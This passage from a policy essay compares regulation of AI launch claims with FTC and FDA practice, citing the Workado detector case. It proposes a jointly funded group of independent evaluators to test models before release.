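Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate and said it had trained the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model was designed for academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it 53% accurate. Random guessing would average 50% on an equal mix of human and AI text.

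The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. Workado paid no fine, but it could face penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. GSK, by contrast, settled for $3 billion, though that settlement covered much more than Study 329.

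Workado was an easy case because its claim was specific and an outside test contradicted it. Launch claims are often vaguer. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A table on the same page gives Astra 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind three Anthropic models with 62.1 to 65.7. A court might treat "most intelligent" as puffery, the legal term for boasts that no reasonable buyer takes literally. It could view the phrase "near-Astra intelligence" in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* the same way.

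The FTC would find it harder to challenge a misleading comparison of accurate scores. OpenAI had evidence for every number in its ARC-AGI-3 row, so the agency would have to show that omitting the difference in harnesses misled customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC does not appear to have brought such a case over a model launch. Even if it did, it would act after customers had bought the product, whereas the FDA checks a drug company's evidence before sale.

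### A common fund for evaluators

AI companies could pay for independent testing without choosing who does it. They would contribute, along with governments and charities, to a common fund that supported several nonprofit evaluators. No single funder would supply most of an evaluator's budget, and companies would have no seats on its board. A company would submit its model at least a week before launch. The evaluator would run it in a standard harness, and also in the company's own harness if the company wished, then publish all the scores on launch day, even if they were disappointing.

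Air pollution research has a precedent in the Health Effects Institute, which receives balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the automobile industry. At the National Academies workshop, David Michaels of George Washington University recommended it as a way to use industry money while balancing biases, and argued that polluters should pay for research but not control it. When industry groups challenged two studies linking air pollution to early deaths in the 1990s, the institute organized a reanalysis of the original data. The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the studies' findings.

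*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, also recommends evaluation outside the leading AI companies, funded by governments and charities rather than by the companies. The report lists RAND among the organizations already doing some of this work, so RAND could benefit from the recommendation.

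A large developer can afford the computing for outside tests. Running one model on all 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems costs at most $20,400, and ARC Prize's most expensive Astra run cost about $26,000. A full launch table with several rivals could cost many times more, but probably still less than the FDA's fee for one drug application. Expert time is harder to find. First Proof needed 30 specialists over two days to grade five systems on ten problems, and a pooled evaluator would have to repeat that grading every few weeks. A fee based on revenue would keep the cost from shutting out small developers.

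Developers worry that an unreleased model or its scores could leak, while evaluators worry that the developer will copy their questions from its servers. Contracts can reduce both risks. OpenAI already agrees not to retain some business customers' data, and evaluators could demand the same terms. Evaluators would also need to retest the model after launch, because the version customers get may not be the one that got the impressive score, as happened with o3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

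An evaluator may come to favor the companies that sustain it, even when the money passes through a common fund, because companies could threaten to leave the fund or withhold early access. A fee required by law would be harder to withdraw, but it would not remove industry's influence. The FDA, for example, negotiates with the industry over drug fees before Congress renews them every five years. Supporting several evaluators would help, because a lenient one would stand out if its scores were regularly higher than the others'. Publishing the full records of each test would let outsiders check the evaluators.

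A migraine trial can count headache days as its primary outcome, but general-purpose AI models have no agreed equivalent. They write software, answer medical questions and do mathematics, and customers disagree about which matters most. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, and trails it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. An index of those two tests would put Astra first unless Humanity's Last Exam counted for more than about 61% of the total. The tests in an index also change. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch but only about 57 in November, presumably because the firm had revised the index.

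The lack of a primary outcome is a strong objection to a single official ranking, but a weaker one to independent testing. The FDA approves drugs for particular uses rather than ranking them by overall quality, and the company has to provide evidence for each use. An AI developer could similarly name the claims it wants to make, such as that its model fixes software bugs better than a certain rival's, and agree with the evaluator on a benchmark and a margin for each. The evaluator would still need to choose some tests itself, or developers would submit only claims they expected the tests to support.
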